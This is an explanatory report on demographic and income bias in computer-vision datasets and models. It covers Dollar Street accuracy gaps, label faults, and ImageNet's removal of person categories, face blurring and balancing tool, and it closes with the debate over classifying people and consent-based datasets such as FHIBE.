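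Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain any model on altered data, so their study shows a close relationship but does not prove cause. LAION's makers filtered the dataset with an earlier CLIP model, and some of that model's biases may already have shaped the data. Girrbach and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

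## Household objects across incomes and countries

The pictures in a training set also affect which stoves, beds and bars of soap a classifier recognizes. To test this, researchers need pictures of the same kinds of object from rich and poor homes. Most have used Dollar Street, a collection from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of global statistics. Its photographers visited families around the world and took pictures of their everyday belongings. Each picture is labeled with the object's name, the country, and the family's monthly consumption in US dollars, adjusted for local prices.

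### Six systems in 2019

DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, which then covered 264 homes in 54 countries, in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", leaving 117 classes and 20,455 pictures. Five of the systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, as they stood in February 2019. The sixth, a network trained on public data, scored 78.8% on ImageNet. Human judges saw each picture with its Dollar Street label and decided whether any of a system's five best guesses matched.

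On average, accuracy was about 10 points lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. All six systems showed this gap, and for some it was wider. Accuracy was also 15 to 20 points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States. An in-house Facebook system gave similar results by country.

Since some countries have many more poor homes than others, the income and country gaps overlap. To separate them, the team repeated the income comparison on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the income gap. But each income group had only about 200 pictures, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

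The study's best-known example is a picture of soap from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food. Microsoft's labels included cheese, bread and cake, and Amazon's included a burger. For a picture of soap from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, IBM's was the only commercial service to include soap in its labels. Most of the other labels were at least things found in a bathroom, such as "sink" and "faucet".

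DeVries and colleagues think accuracy falls partly because the objects look different and partly because they appear in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They attribute both problems to training data that has few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia, and to developers' use of English search terms to collect it. To illustrate the effect of language, they searched Flickr for words such as "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, and got visibly different pictures. They show only a few results for each search, so the comparison doesn't measure how large the difference is.

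All the judges lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues believe this had very little effect, but they give no figures. A judge who does not recognise an object could reject a correct guess or accept a wrong one, so the direction of any error is unclear. The study also provides little evidence about ImageNet in particular, because the companies had not disclosed what they trained their systems on. Later studies directly tested models trained on ImageNet.

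### What sets pictures from poorer homes apart

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, looked for the visual differences behind the gap. They took about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures whose classes match categories in ImageNet-21K. For each class they chose three reference pictures, usually those a ResNet-50 network recognised most confidently. Ten annotators in Southeast Asia compared every other picture with these references and marked which of 16 factors, such as colour, pose, background or texture, set it apart.

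Most factors were about equally common at every income level, but texture was more common at lower incomes. Annotators marked it for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

The team then tested CLIP, whose top-5 accuracy was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. To see which factors went with its mistakes, they computed an error ratio for each:

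error ratio = (P(factor | error) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among the errors as among all the pictures, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. For low-income homes, the highest ratios were 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for occlusion (something hiding part of the object) and 0.9 for darker lighting. For high-income homes, the highest ratio was 2.8, for objects that were small in the picture.

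Texture can account for only a minority of the errors. A ratio of 1.7 means texture is 2.7 times as common among errors as among all pictures, so annotators marked it in at most about 28% of CLIP's errors on low-income homes (2.7 × 10.2%). The method is also somewhat circular, because a network chose the reference pictures, and a picture that differs from them is likely to be hard for networks.

One experiment gives firmer evidence that texture matters. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income pictures marked for texture, top-5 accuracy was 25.2% for the ordinary network and 29.3% for the less texture-reliant one. Across all pictures, the difference was only 0.8 percentage points.

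Some objects vary in appearance with income far more than others. Roofs, ceilings and nappies in poor homes look quite different from those in rich homes, while vegetable plots look much the same. Accuracy dropped about three times as much between income groups for the quarter of classes that varied most as for the quarter that varied least.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations, image resolution and the number of pictures in a category. They found almost no correlation between accuracy and resolution in dots per inch. Picture quality could still matter, because dots per inch do not measure light or focus, and darker lighting was one of the three factors most associated with errors in poor homes. The number of ImageNet-21K pictures in a category was also only weakly related to accuracy, with correlations below 0.25. That number does not measure variety, since a stove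 category can have thousands of pictures but hardly any of clay stoves.

### Whether better ImageNet scores closed the gap

Accuracy on ImageNet rose greatly between 2012 and 2023. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) examined how much models had also improved at recognizing household objects around the world. They tested 98 models, from networks trained only on ImageNet-1K to large versions of CLIP. For each test set, they fitted a straight line relating the models' accuracy on that set to their accuracy on ImageNet. A slope of 1 means that a model one point better on ImageNet tends to be one point better on the other test.

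| Test set | What it contains | Slope | Net improvement across the models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | newly collected pictures for the same categories | 1.18 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | drawings | 1.37 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | art and other renditions | 1.50 | 73.4 |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual poses and settings | 1.46 | 51.8 |
| Dollar Street | household objects by country and income | 0.53 | 18.9 |

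Accuracy on Dollar Street improved less than half as fast as accuracy on the other tests. It rose almost twice as fast on pictures from Europe as on pictures from Africa, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. The gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model.

A tripled gap may be less serious than it sounds, because a model that recognises few pictures from any region cannot have a large gap. Suppose, using invented figures, that an early model recognises 8% of European pictures and 4% of African ones, and a later model recognises 40% and 26%. The gap has grown from 4 percentage points to 14, but the later model is much better for both regions, and Africa's relative shortfall has fallen from a half to about a third.

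The comparison also mixes region with income. Gustafson and colleagues found that 55% of the African pictures in Dollar Street come from low-income homes, while none of the European ones do. Richards and colleagues got milder results on GeoDE, a collection of about 61,000 pictures gathered from six regions for geographic variety. The regional gap there was 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and it did not widen predictably as ImageNet accuracy rose. So the evidence that progress on ImageNet widened the gap comes only from Dollar Street.

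More training data and larger models did not help, but Richards and colleagues found that it helped to retrain only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network on Dollar Street pictures.

| | Average accuracy before | After | Regional gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Some of the large gain on Dollar Street probably comes from learning that collection's labels, since its classes do not match ImageNet's exactly. This is less likely to explain the gain on GeoDE, which has different classes and supplied no training images. The frozen layers must already have distinguished many objects that the last layer misnamed, so in this case much of the bias was in the step from visual features to category names.

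### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still do worse on pictures from poor homes. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a Meta model that learns from unlabeled pictures, and compares it with two predecessors on Dollar Street. The last two columns below are calculated from its accuracy figures.

| Model | Low-income homes | Middle-income | High-income | Gap between low and high, in points | Error rate for low-income homes divided by that for high-income |
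|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 3.3 |

The accuracy gap between rich and poor homes is slowly shrinking in percentage points, but models are still about three times as likely to misrecognise a picture from a poor home as one from a rich home. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose by 2.2 points for low-income homes and 0.4 for high-income ones. Richards and colleagues found that the gap widened among weaker models. The two findings are compatible, because a model that already recognises 90% of the objects in rich homes has little room to improve there.

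*STAMP* (September 2026), a paper on predicting how well models perform on unfamiliar pictures, tested 27 models pretrained on ImageNet. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to be more accurate on Dollar Street, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The paper proposes a score for how consistently a model responds to different pictures of the same thing. Models with higher scores were more accurate at every income level, but their advantage was larger, in percentage points, on pictures from richer homes. Relative to overall accuracy, the gap between richer and poorer homes showed no clear trend. The test used only 1,600 pictures, from homes with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841, so it left out the poorest families.

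Caption-trained models have the same problem. For *SigLIP 2* (2025), Google added captions in many languages to the training data and filtered it to weaken gender associations. The filter seems to have worked. At one model size, the older SigLIP associated random objects with men rather than women 85.5% of the time, and SigLIP 2 did so about 57% of the time. Dollar Street accuracy at that size rose from 52.1% to 55.2%. But when the developers broke the results down by income, they found very minor benefits or none.

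The choice of captions can also widen the gap. *No Filter* (2024) compared models trained on captions from around the world with models trained on only the English ones. Keeping only English captions raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on Dollar Street, with the largest losses for low-income and non-Western homes. This comparison is stronger evidence about language than the Flickr searches, because it measures the effect on trained models.

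Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found a similar pattern at a much larger scale. As training data grew to 100 billion examples, accuracy levelled off on many common Western-centred tests but kept improving on tests of cultural diversity. Filtering the data for quality, which usually raises scores on standard tests, could make the data less culturally diverse. Developers who choose training data by its effect on ImageNet accuracy may therefore end up with models that recognise objects from poorer homes less accurately.

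### A pot labelled "refrigerator"

Some of the errors measured on Dollar Street may be faults in the test. DeVries and colleagues noticed that the collection sometimes labels an object by its use. In low-income homes, for example, the objects labelled "refrigerators" can be pots and pans that keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" has recognised the object correctly, but the test counts this as an error.

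Such labels could produce a gap on their own. Suppose a system recognises 80% of objects at every income level, but 12% of the labels in the poorest homes name a use and none do in the richest. If the system never outputs those labels, its measured accuracy will be 80% for the richest homes and about 70% for the poorest (0.88 × 80%). That would match the 10-point gap from 2019, although the system recognises objects equally well at every income level.

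Annotators recruited by Gustafson and colleagues disagreed with the Dollar Street label for 2,476 pictures, or 18.1%. The team then showed these pictures to people in several countries, who rejected the label about half the time. This suggests that roughly 9% of labels are doubtful, and the share could be higher for pictures of poor homes. Among the disputed pictures, people rejected 88% of the labels for toilet paper, 84% for refrigerators and 79% for toothbrushes. Poor families might use substitutes for all three.

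People from the region where a picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere 46.8%. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional ideas about what a word means are not a major source of variation in Dollar Street. But the same figures support the complaint about the test, because local people also thought many of the labels were wrong.

Label faults are unlikely to explain the whole income gap. For them to produce all of DINOv3's gap, about 23% of the labels on photos from low-income homes would have to be wrong in this way, even if every label for high-income homes were right. The soap from Nepal was labelled correctly, so "cheese" was a wrong answer. GeoDE also shows a regional gap, although a much smaller one.

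Tests on rooms instead of objects also found a gap. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) used about 1,200 Dollar Street pictures of rooms such as kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms. They asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to name each room, and grouped countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

| Country's level of development | Correct | Vague answer, such as "room" or "dwelling" |
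|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% |
| High | 79% | 15% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% |

If the vague answers all counted as errors, GPT-4V named a specific wrong room for about 20% of the pictures from the least developed countries and 4% of those from the most developed. That gap of about 16 points is much smaller than the 48-point gap in accuracy, but the rate is still five times as high for the least developed countries. The refrigerator problem can also affect room labels, since a family may cook and sleep in the same room.

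Greene and colleagues also tested six older networks trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. For 27% of the pictures, the networks' top five guesses included a label such as "slum", "jail cell" or "junkyard", and this happened more often for poorer homes. The test itself can't explain these answers, because the pictures showed people's homes, not jail cells.

### Labelling objects by what they are for

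If names cause part of the gap, describing objects by their purpose should reduce it. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a newer version of Dollar Street with 38,479 pictures from 63 countries. An affordance is what an object lets someone do. A bed, a straw mat in Malawi and a charpai (a woven bed) in Nepal look different, but people sleep on all three.

The team used a language model to write a short description of the purpose of each of 270 topics, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed". They had 21 people from seven countries compare a sample of the descriptions with the pictures, and 90% of the judgements were favourable. They then tested CLIP as follows:

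1. Take a topic with N pictures, and have CLIP rank every picture in the collection by its similarity to the topic's name.
2. Keep the top N pictures. The share of the topic's own pictures that appear among them is the recall.
3. Compute recall separately for the richer and the poorer homes, and subtract to get the gap.
4. Repeat with the description of the purpose in place of the name.

The gap shrank by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the team repeated the test with SigLIP 2. With the descriptions, CLIP found many kinds of stove, couch and water source that it had missed when given only the name.

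However, describing objects only by their purpose lowered CLIP's recall overall. A search for an object that cleans dishes also returned cooking utensils, and describing toilet paper as something to clean oneself with returned cleaning equipment. Part of the narrower gap between rich and poor homes may therefore come from worse results for rich homes. Combining the name with the purpose, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better, improving recall markedly for poorer homes and lowering it only slightly for richer ones.

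The result also supports the complaint about refrigerators. Dollar Street filed straw mats under "bed", so a query about sleeping fits its categories better than the word "bed" does. Some of the original gap evidently came from labels that didn't match the pictures. Nwatu and colleagues put the share of mismatched labels at 38.25%, about twice the share that Gustafson's annotators disputed. But Nwatu's team used AI models to identify the objects and compare the names, and these models may misname more objects in poor homes.

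Nwatu and colleagues changed the text they gave to already trained models and did not train a new one, so their study tests the wording of categories directly but the design of training sets only indirectly. A classifier with ImageNet's fixed list cannot take a description as input, so its developers would have to relabel the training pictures and retrain it instead. It would then have to learn a single category from straw mats, charpais and four-poster beds, which could be as difficult as "conversational partner" was.

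### Objects with no category

Nwatu and colleagues also searched the category lists of seven datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled collection. ImageNet-1K had eight: screen, rocking chair, yurt, paddle, lotion, sleeping bag, barrel and fountain. Open Images, with almost 20,000 labels, had 61, while GeoDE, with 40 classes, had none. The charpai, the clay pot, the jerrycan and the washboard were among the 34 objects missing from all seven.

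The figure of eight is probably a little low, because the search depended on wording. "Fragrance" and "electric heater" count as missing, although ImageNet-1K has categories for perfume and space heaters. The figure also reflects more than cultural bias, since the 100 objects include keycards, massage chairs, laundry pods and bladeless fans, which are not typical of poor homes.

Still, leaving an object out of ImageNet-1K's categories matters more when a family relies mainly on that object for a task. A household that owns a massage chair probably also has ordinary chairs, and ImageNet-1K has categories for several kinds, but a family that carries all its water in jerrycans may have no other container for the classifier to recognise.

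## Attempts to repair ImageNet and the dispute over classifying people

Relabelling the validation images and describing objects by their purpose correct mistakes about objects, but the ImageNet team's own repairs mostly concern people. Since 2019 the team has removed most of the person categories, designed a tool to balance the demographics of the people shown in the rest, and blurred the faces in ImageNet-1K. These repairs only help if developers train on the repaired data, and most have not.

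### Removing categories

In March 2021 the team released a cleaned version of the full dataset, usually called the Winter 2021 version. It keeps the 158 person categories that passed the tests for offensiveness and imageability. Luccioni and Crawford counted the changes.

| | Fall 2011 | Winter 2021 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21,841 | 19,167 | 2,674 |
| Person categories | 2,832 | 158 | 2,674 |
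| Images | 14,197,087 | 13,153,500 | 1,043,587 |
| Unique images | 12,845,700 | 11,861,470 | 984,230 |

The figure of 2,702 removed categories in ImageNet's announcement is probably a mistake. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, also gives 2,674 for its copy of the release.

The removal had little effect on developers. The dataset lost 7.4% of its images, and ImageNet-1K lost none. The removal also eliminated some harmless and fairly visible categories, such as "folk dancer" and "mover", because workers had rated them below 4 for imageability.

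The removal was also incomplete. Many pictures in the full dataset have more than one label, so deleting a category does not always delete its pictures. Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from 1,424 of the old labels were still in the Winter 2021 version under another category, about 2.5% of the images the team meant to remove. Some of these cases are innocuous, such as pictures of a "songstress" that remain under "singer". But in others the remaining label names underwear or a body part, as with pictures from "cover girl" that remain under "G-string" and pictures from "lover" that remain under "bosom".

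The 158 surviving categories also have faults. Two are called "captain" and two are called "runner", each with its own definition and pictures. Whether someone is a "friend" or a "stranger" depends on who is looking. "President" and "ex-president" are both on the list, and all the presidents shown are American. "Legal representative" contains only men in business suits, and some of the pictures under "sleeper" and "zookeeper" show animals. The students reviewed only the category names, so they could not have found the misplaced animals.

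### Balancing the people who remain

Yang and colleagues designed a web tool to even out who appears in a category. The user chooses an attribute, such as gender, and at least two groups within it. The tool then works as follows:

1. If any chosen group has fewer than 10 pictures, it refuses the request.
2. It takes the smallest group and leaves out 10% of its pictures.
3. It cuts every other group to the same size.

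Suppose a category has 60 pictures of men and 30 of women. The tool leaves out 3 of the pictures of women, leaving 27, and then keeps 27 of the pictures of men. The user gets 54 of the original 90 pictures.

The tool leaves out some women to protect privacy. The team did not want to reveal how it had labelled any individual, and if the tool removed only men, anyone could compare the balanced set with the full category and conclude that each missing person had been labelled "male". The 10% rule adds some doubt, but not much, because 33 of the 36 missing pictures are of men. Someone who guesses "male" for a missing picture will be right 92% of the time, compared with 67% for a picture drawn from the whole category.

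Balancing by skin colour removes far more pictures. The 158 categories average about 846 images each. In the categories the team studied, an average of 6.2% of pictures showed dark skin, which would be about 52 pictures in a category of that size. The tool would keep 47 of them and 47 from each of the two lighter groups, for a total of 141, or a sixth of the category (counting each picture under one skin tone only). Yang and colleagues estimated that they could offer balancing by gender for 131 categories, by skin colour for 117, and by age for 81 if children were left out.

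The tool balances only one attribute at a time, because balancing two would leave too few pictures. The 27 men and 27 women in the example could therefore all be light-skinned. The tool also adds no pictures. Yang and colleagues considered collecting more for the smaller groups, but expected the search engines to return the same biased results. Balancing each category separately would also leave the association between Black people and basketball in place.

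Outsiders probably never got to use the tool. The team promised in 2019 to release it, and Technology Networks' *Can we make computer vision less biased?* described it in 2020. But the project page by Yang and colleagues links only to the paper, its citation details and a blog post.

### Blurring faces

Removal and balancing apply to the full dataset. For ImageNet-1K, the team turned to the privacy of people who appear incidentally in pictures of other things. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial face detector from Amazon on all 1,431,093 images and paid Mechanical Turk workers to correct its results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. The share ranged from 0.1% for rock beauty, a tropical fish, to 97.5% for bridegroom.

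The workers were included partly for fairness. Face detectors are known to perform unequally across racial groups and between men and women, so a detector alone would probably have given some groups less privacy. In 20 categories chosen for their difficulty, the detector missed an average of 2.15 faces per 50 pictures, and the workers' corrections reduced that to 0.95.

The team then trained 15 networks on the original pictures and on the blurred ones, and tested each on the kind of pictures it was trained on. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and top-5 accuracy by 0.4. The drop was much larger for things people hold or wear near the face. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for "harmonica", 8.7 for "mask" and 6.0 for "snorkel".

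Blurring faces lowered top-1 accuracy by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and raised it by 16.9 for "Siberian husky", although most of those pictures contain no human face. The two categories look so alike that networks choose between them almost arbitrarily, and blurring happened to shift the choice towards "Siberian husky". Top-5 accuracy hardly changed for either.

Blurring faces did no clear harm to pretraining. Networks pretrained on the blurred pictures did about as well as those pretrained on the originals at recognising objects and scenes and at locating objects. The team also tested whether they could recognise attributes of celebrities' faces, such as smiling, where blurring might be expected to hurt. Some networks did worse and others did better.

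Blurring half a million faces lowers scores by only 0.7 points, but that is more than the 0.4-point lead LiAuto-MindViT has over its closest rival. A researcher who switched to blurred pictures while everyone else kept using the originals would appear to fall behind. The ImageNet team told VentureBeat that it planned to withdraw the originals, which would solve this problem (*ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*). The website still offered both versions when Luccioni and Crawford published their review in 2024.

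In their face study, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that blurring does not guarantee privacy, because people and programs can sometimes identify a person from clothing or height. Blurring would probably have prevented Prabhu and Birhane from using face-search websites to find the names of women in sexualised pictures, but it leaves those pictures in the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane had already suggested blurring faces, and they complained publicly when the first version of the study did not cite them. A later version cites them.

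### Which versions developers use

Luccioni and Crawford also checked which version of the full dataset developers had used for pretraining. They examined 65 models of 14 types in timm, a large public library of pretrained vision models. The last column below is calculated from the model years they list.

| Version used | Models | Of these, from 2022 or 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2011 | 24 | 9 |
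| Google's own copy | 32 | 4 |
| Microsoft's own copy | 6 | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 2 | 0 |
| Winter 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 20 |

Only one of the 65 models, MViTv2, used the cleaned version. Most were trained before its release, but MViTv2 is also the only one among the 20 trained afterward that used it. Google's copy is the Fall 2011 version with two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher". Microsoft's copy also keeps the categories that the team later removed.

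ImageNet-21K-P, the "processed" version, has only 11,221 categories because its makers dropped those with fewer than 500 images, whatever their names. The smaller number makes it easy to mistake for a cleaned version. Academic Torrents hosts a copy made from the Fall 2011 files, *ImageNet-21K-P dataset (processed from fall11_whole.tar)*, so anyone can still download it without going through the ImageNet website.

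Papers from 2025 and 2026 show both the old and the cleaned data in use. They are not a random sample, so they cannot give an updated share, but the old models are clearly still common:

- *Miles* (2026), on teaching a network new categories without losing the old ones, starts from timm's ViT-B/16 weights. Luccioni and Crawford traced timm's models of this type to Google's copy.
- *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) uses a ViT-B/16 from 2020, which is older than the cleaned version.
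- *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests at least ten models pretrained on the full ImageNet, including types that Luccioni and Crawford traced to the Fall 2011 version.
- *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), from November, includes Microsoft's BEiT, another Fall 2011 model.
- *Beyond Resolution* (2026) includes MViTv2, the one model with cleaned data, next to an older Swin model without it.

Evidence on newly trained models is more mixed. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025) reports pretraining on about 22,000 categories, more than the cleaned version has. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) used a processed version with 10,450 categories, which probably came from the cleaned release, since the processed version made from Fall 2011 files has 11,221. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) lists 13.15 million images for ImageNet-21K, which matches the Winter 2021 count.

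That last project also used ImageNet's pictures without relying on its category names. Its developers searched 2 billion web images for ones similar to pictures in ImageNet and other collections, and the matches made up most of their 161 million training images. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how Meta had built the training set for its DINOv2 model in much the same way. Such a search will tend to bring in more of what ImageNet already has, so ImageNet's choice of pictures can influence models that never see its labels.

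Researchers have a legitimate reason to keep using old weights. *Miles* reran the competing methods with the same pretrained weights so that any difference in results would come from the methods. Switching to a cleaned model would mean running them all again. Crawford and Paglen predicted part of this in 2019, when they wrote that taking a dataset offline does not undo its use in existing systems. They also pointed out that deleting a dataset makes it harder for outsiders to trace the source of a system's biases.

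It is uncertain how much harm the old categories do inside these models. Luccioni, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, argues that associations learned from racist and misogynistic categories carry over even after a developer replaces the category list, for example in predictive policing. This is plausible because biases planted in pretraining sometimes survive fine-tuning, but Luccioni offers no experiment. The direct test would be to train one copy of a network on the Fall 2011 version and another on the Winter 2021 version, then fine-tune both and compare them.

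### What the word "safe" covered

In their review, Luccioni and Crawford also criticise the cleaned version and ask for whom some of its pictures are supposed to be safe. They found that the category "model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people photographed asleep on trains and in parks, apparently without their knowledge, and "birth" includes a close-up of a woman giving birth.

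Part of this criticism rests on a misreading. Luccioni and Crawford write that the graduate students judged whether images were offensive, but the students judged only category names and definitions. "Birth" is a harmless word, so the students were right to label it "safe." Yang and colleagues had warned that "safe" referred only to the name.

This explains how the pictures got through, but it does not excuse leaving them in the dataset. The team wrote in October 2019 that it was also dealing with questionable photographs, but in its 2021 announcement it mentioned only the removed categories and the blurred faces. Someone who downloads a dataset advertised as filtered could reasonably assume that a person had looked at the pictures.

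### Whether to classify people at all

The deeper disagreement is about whether a better-filtered set of person categories would be acceptable. Luccioni and Crawford think it would not. They use the term "automated essentialism" for sorting human identity into fixed categories by appearance. They argue that identity depends on a person's relationships, history and own account of themselves, which a photograph does not contain. A stranger who assigns an identity from a picture is therefore making it up, and that guess becomes the correct answer in the dataset. On this view, removing slurs does not fix the basic fault, because labels such as "grandma" and "acquaintance" are also guesses.

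Crawford and Paglen make a related case against balancing in their criticism of Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM built after critics showed that the company's software often failed on darker faces. It contains almost a million photographs from Flickr, chosen for an even spread of skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. IBM's researchers even measured the shape of the skull. Crawford and Paglen object that the people in the photographs had no say, that the measurements recall nineteenth-century race science, and that the main effect of an even spread is to make surveillance work on more people. The last objection is serious for anyone who treats equal accuracy as the goal, because a person whom the police are watching gains nothing from a camera that recognises everyone equally well.

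Yang and colleagues, of the ImageNet team, write that each use of classifying people needs its own ethical judgement, and they give identifying swimmers for safety monitoring as one that might be justified. Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team, told Technology Networks that researchers need to collect data at scale and will use crowdsourcing to do it, so people with technical expertise should take part in the debate. If she is right, carefully filtering the old categories is better than leaving them in place.

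The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that even a harmless label can be impossible to read from a picture. But the team publishes the remaining labels with a warning, while Luccioni and Crawford want datasets that assign no categories to people. The low uptake of the cleaned files favours the critics, because if most developers never switched to them, few of them probably follow the cautions in the paper.

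Three of the surviving categories show where each argument is strong. A useful test is whether a label could be true of one person and false of another when their photographs are identical.

"Mother" fails this check because a picture can't show whether a woman holding a child is the child's mother, an aunt or a childminder. Balancing the images by skin colour would vary the women shown but wouldn't make motherhood visible, and the tool would presumably not allow balancing by gender because the category lacks images of fathers. A category for an adult holding a child would describe what the picture shows, as does the team's suggested replacement for "basketball player".

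The category "rapper" is hard to judge from a photograph, which can show someone performing with a microphone but not whether they are rapping or singing, or what they do for a living. Luccioni and Crawford found that the category's pictures show only Black men, which is compatible with the team's figure of 66.4% for dark skin if the workers classed some Black men's skin as medium. Balancing could weaken the link between skin colour and the label if there are enough pictures of lighter-skinned rappers. But a classifier trained on the balanced set would still label some singers as rappers, and it could not learn what women rappers look like from pictures of men.

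"Scuba diver" is a defensible label because anyone underwater with a tank and a regulator is scuba diving, and the label makes no claim about their character or family. Workers sometimes could not even tell the diver's gender. The charge of essentialism is weak here, provided that the label refers to the activity and classifiers aren't expected to recognise divers when they aren't diving. The objection about consent still applies, since the divers did not agree to be in the dataset either.

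The critics' objections hold for many labels besides slurs, but their conclusion is too broad if it rules out naming what a person is visibly doing. The team's imageability filter did not separate labels for visible activities, such as "scuba diver", from labels for things a photo can't establish, such as "mother", because both score well on it.

### Collections made with consent

Some newer datasets show people who agreed to take part. Luccioni and Crawford cite Meta's video dataset Casual Conversations as a first step. Its participants were paid and reported their own age and gender. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious example, a set of photographs called FHIBE from Sony's AI research division, and compares it with both versions of Casual Conversations.

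| | Casual Conversations, version 1 | Casual Conversations, version 2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images or video frames | 45,186 | 26,467 | 10,318 |
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Share from Africa | 0% | 0% | 44.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 0% | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Europe | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| North America | 100% | 7.7% | 6.0% |

The people in FHIBE come from 81 countries and areas. They submitted photographs of themselves and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, so nobody had to guess these from a face. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony promises to replace the pictures as far as it can. The team used an image generator to paint over strangers in the background.

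The labels let researchers look for the cause of an error as well as measure its size. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worse on people who use "he", and baldness was part of the reason. In another test, person detectors did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. One detector's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and skin tone made no significant difference in pictures that showed most of the body.

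FHIBE also revealed biases in caption-trained models. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes gave answers such as "thief" or "drug dealer" when asked about a person's occupation. When asked what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

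Such collections are used more for testing than for training, mainly because of their cost. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and a data platform. It kept only 10,318 of the pictures, so each usable one cost about $30, excluding the fixed costs. At that price, a training set as large as ImageNet-1K would cost around $38 million. Pictures of objects are much cheaper. At GeoDE's $1.08 per image, a set of that size would cost about $1.4 million.

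Consent is also hard to verify. Xiang and colleagues rejected 5,855 pictures because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 more because they suspected the submitter was not the person shown. They then checked a random 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 online, which suggests that a few per cent of the rest may not be genuine either. Fair pay may have encouraged people to submit photographs of someone else.

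FHIBE's pictures are also less varied than those from the web. People tend to stand close to the camera and in the centre of the frame. Many models scored better on FHIBE than on web-based test sets, so it may understate how often they fail in ordinary use. When Xiang and colleagues divided people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together, they also found that the 1,234 resulting groups had a median of only 9 pictures each.

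The right to withdraw is easier to honor in a test set than in a training set. Sony can delete a picture from FHIBE, and later tests will not include it, but a model already trained on that picture would have to be retrained to remove its influence.

Getting people's consent and letting them label themselves would answer the complaints that ImageNet took their photographs without asking and that strangers decided who they were. But neither would make it legitimate to train a classifier on those labels and run it on other people. A classifier trained on the genders that willing participants reported would still guess the gender of other people, who had not agreed to it.
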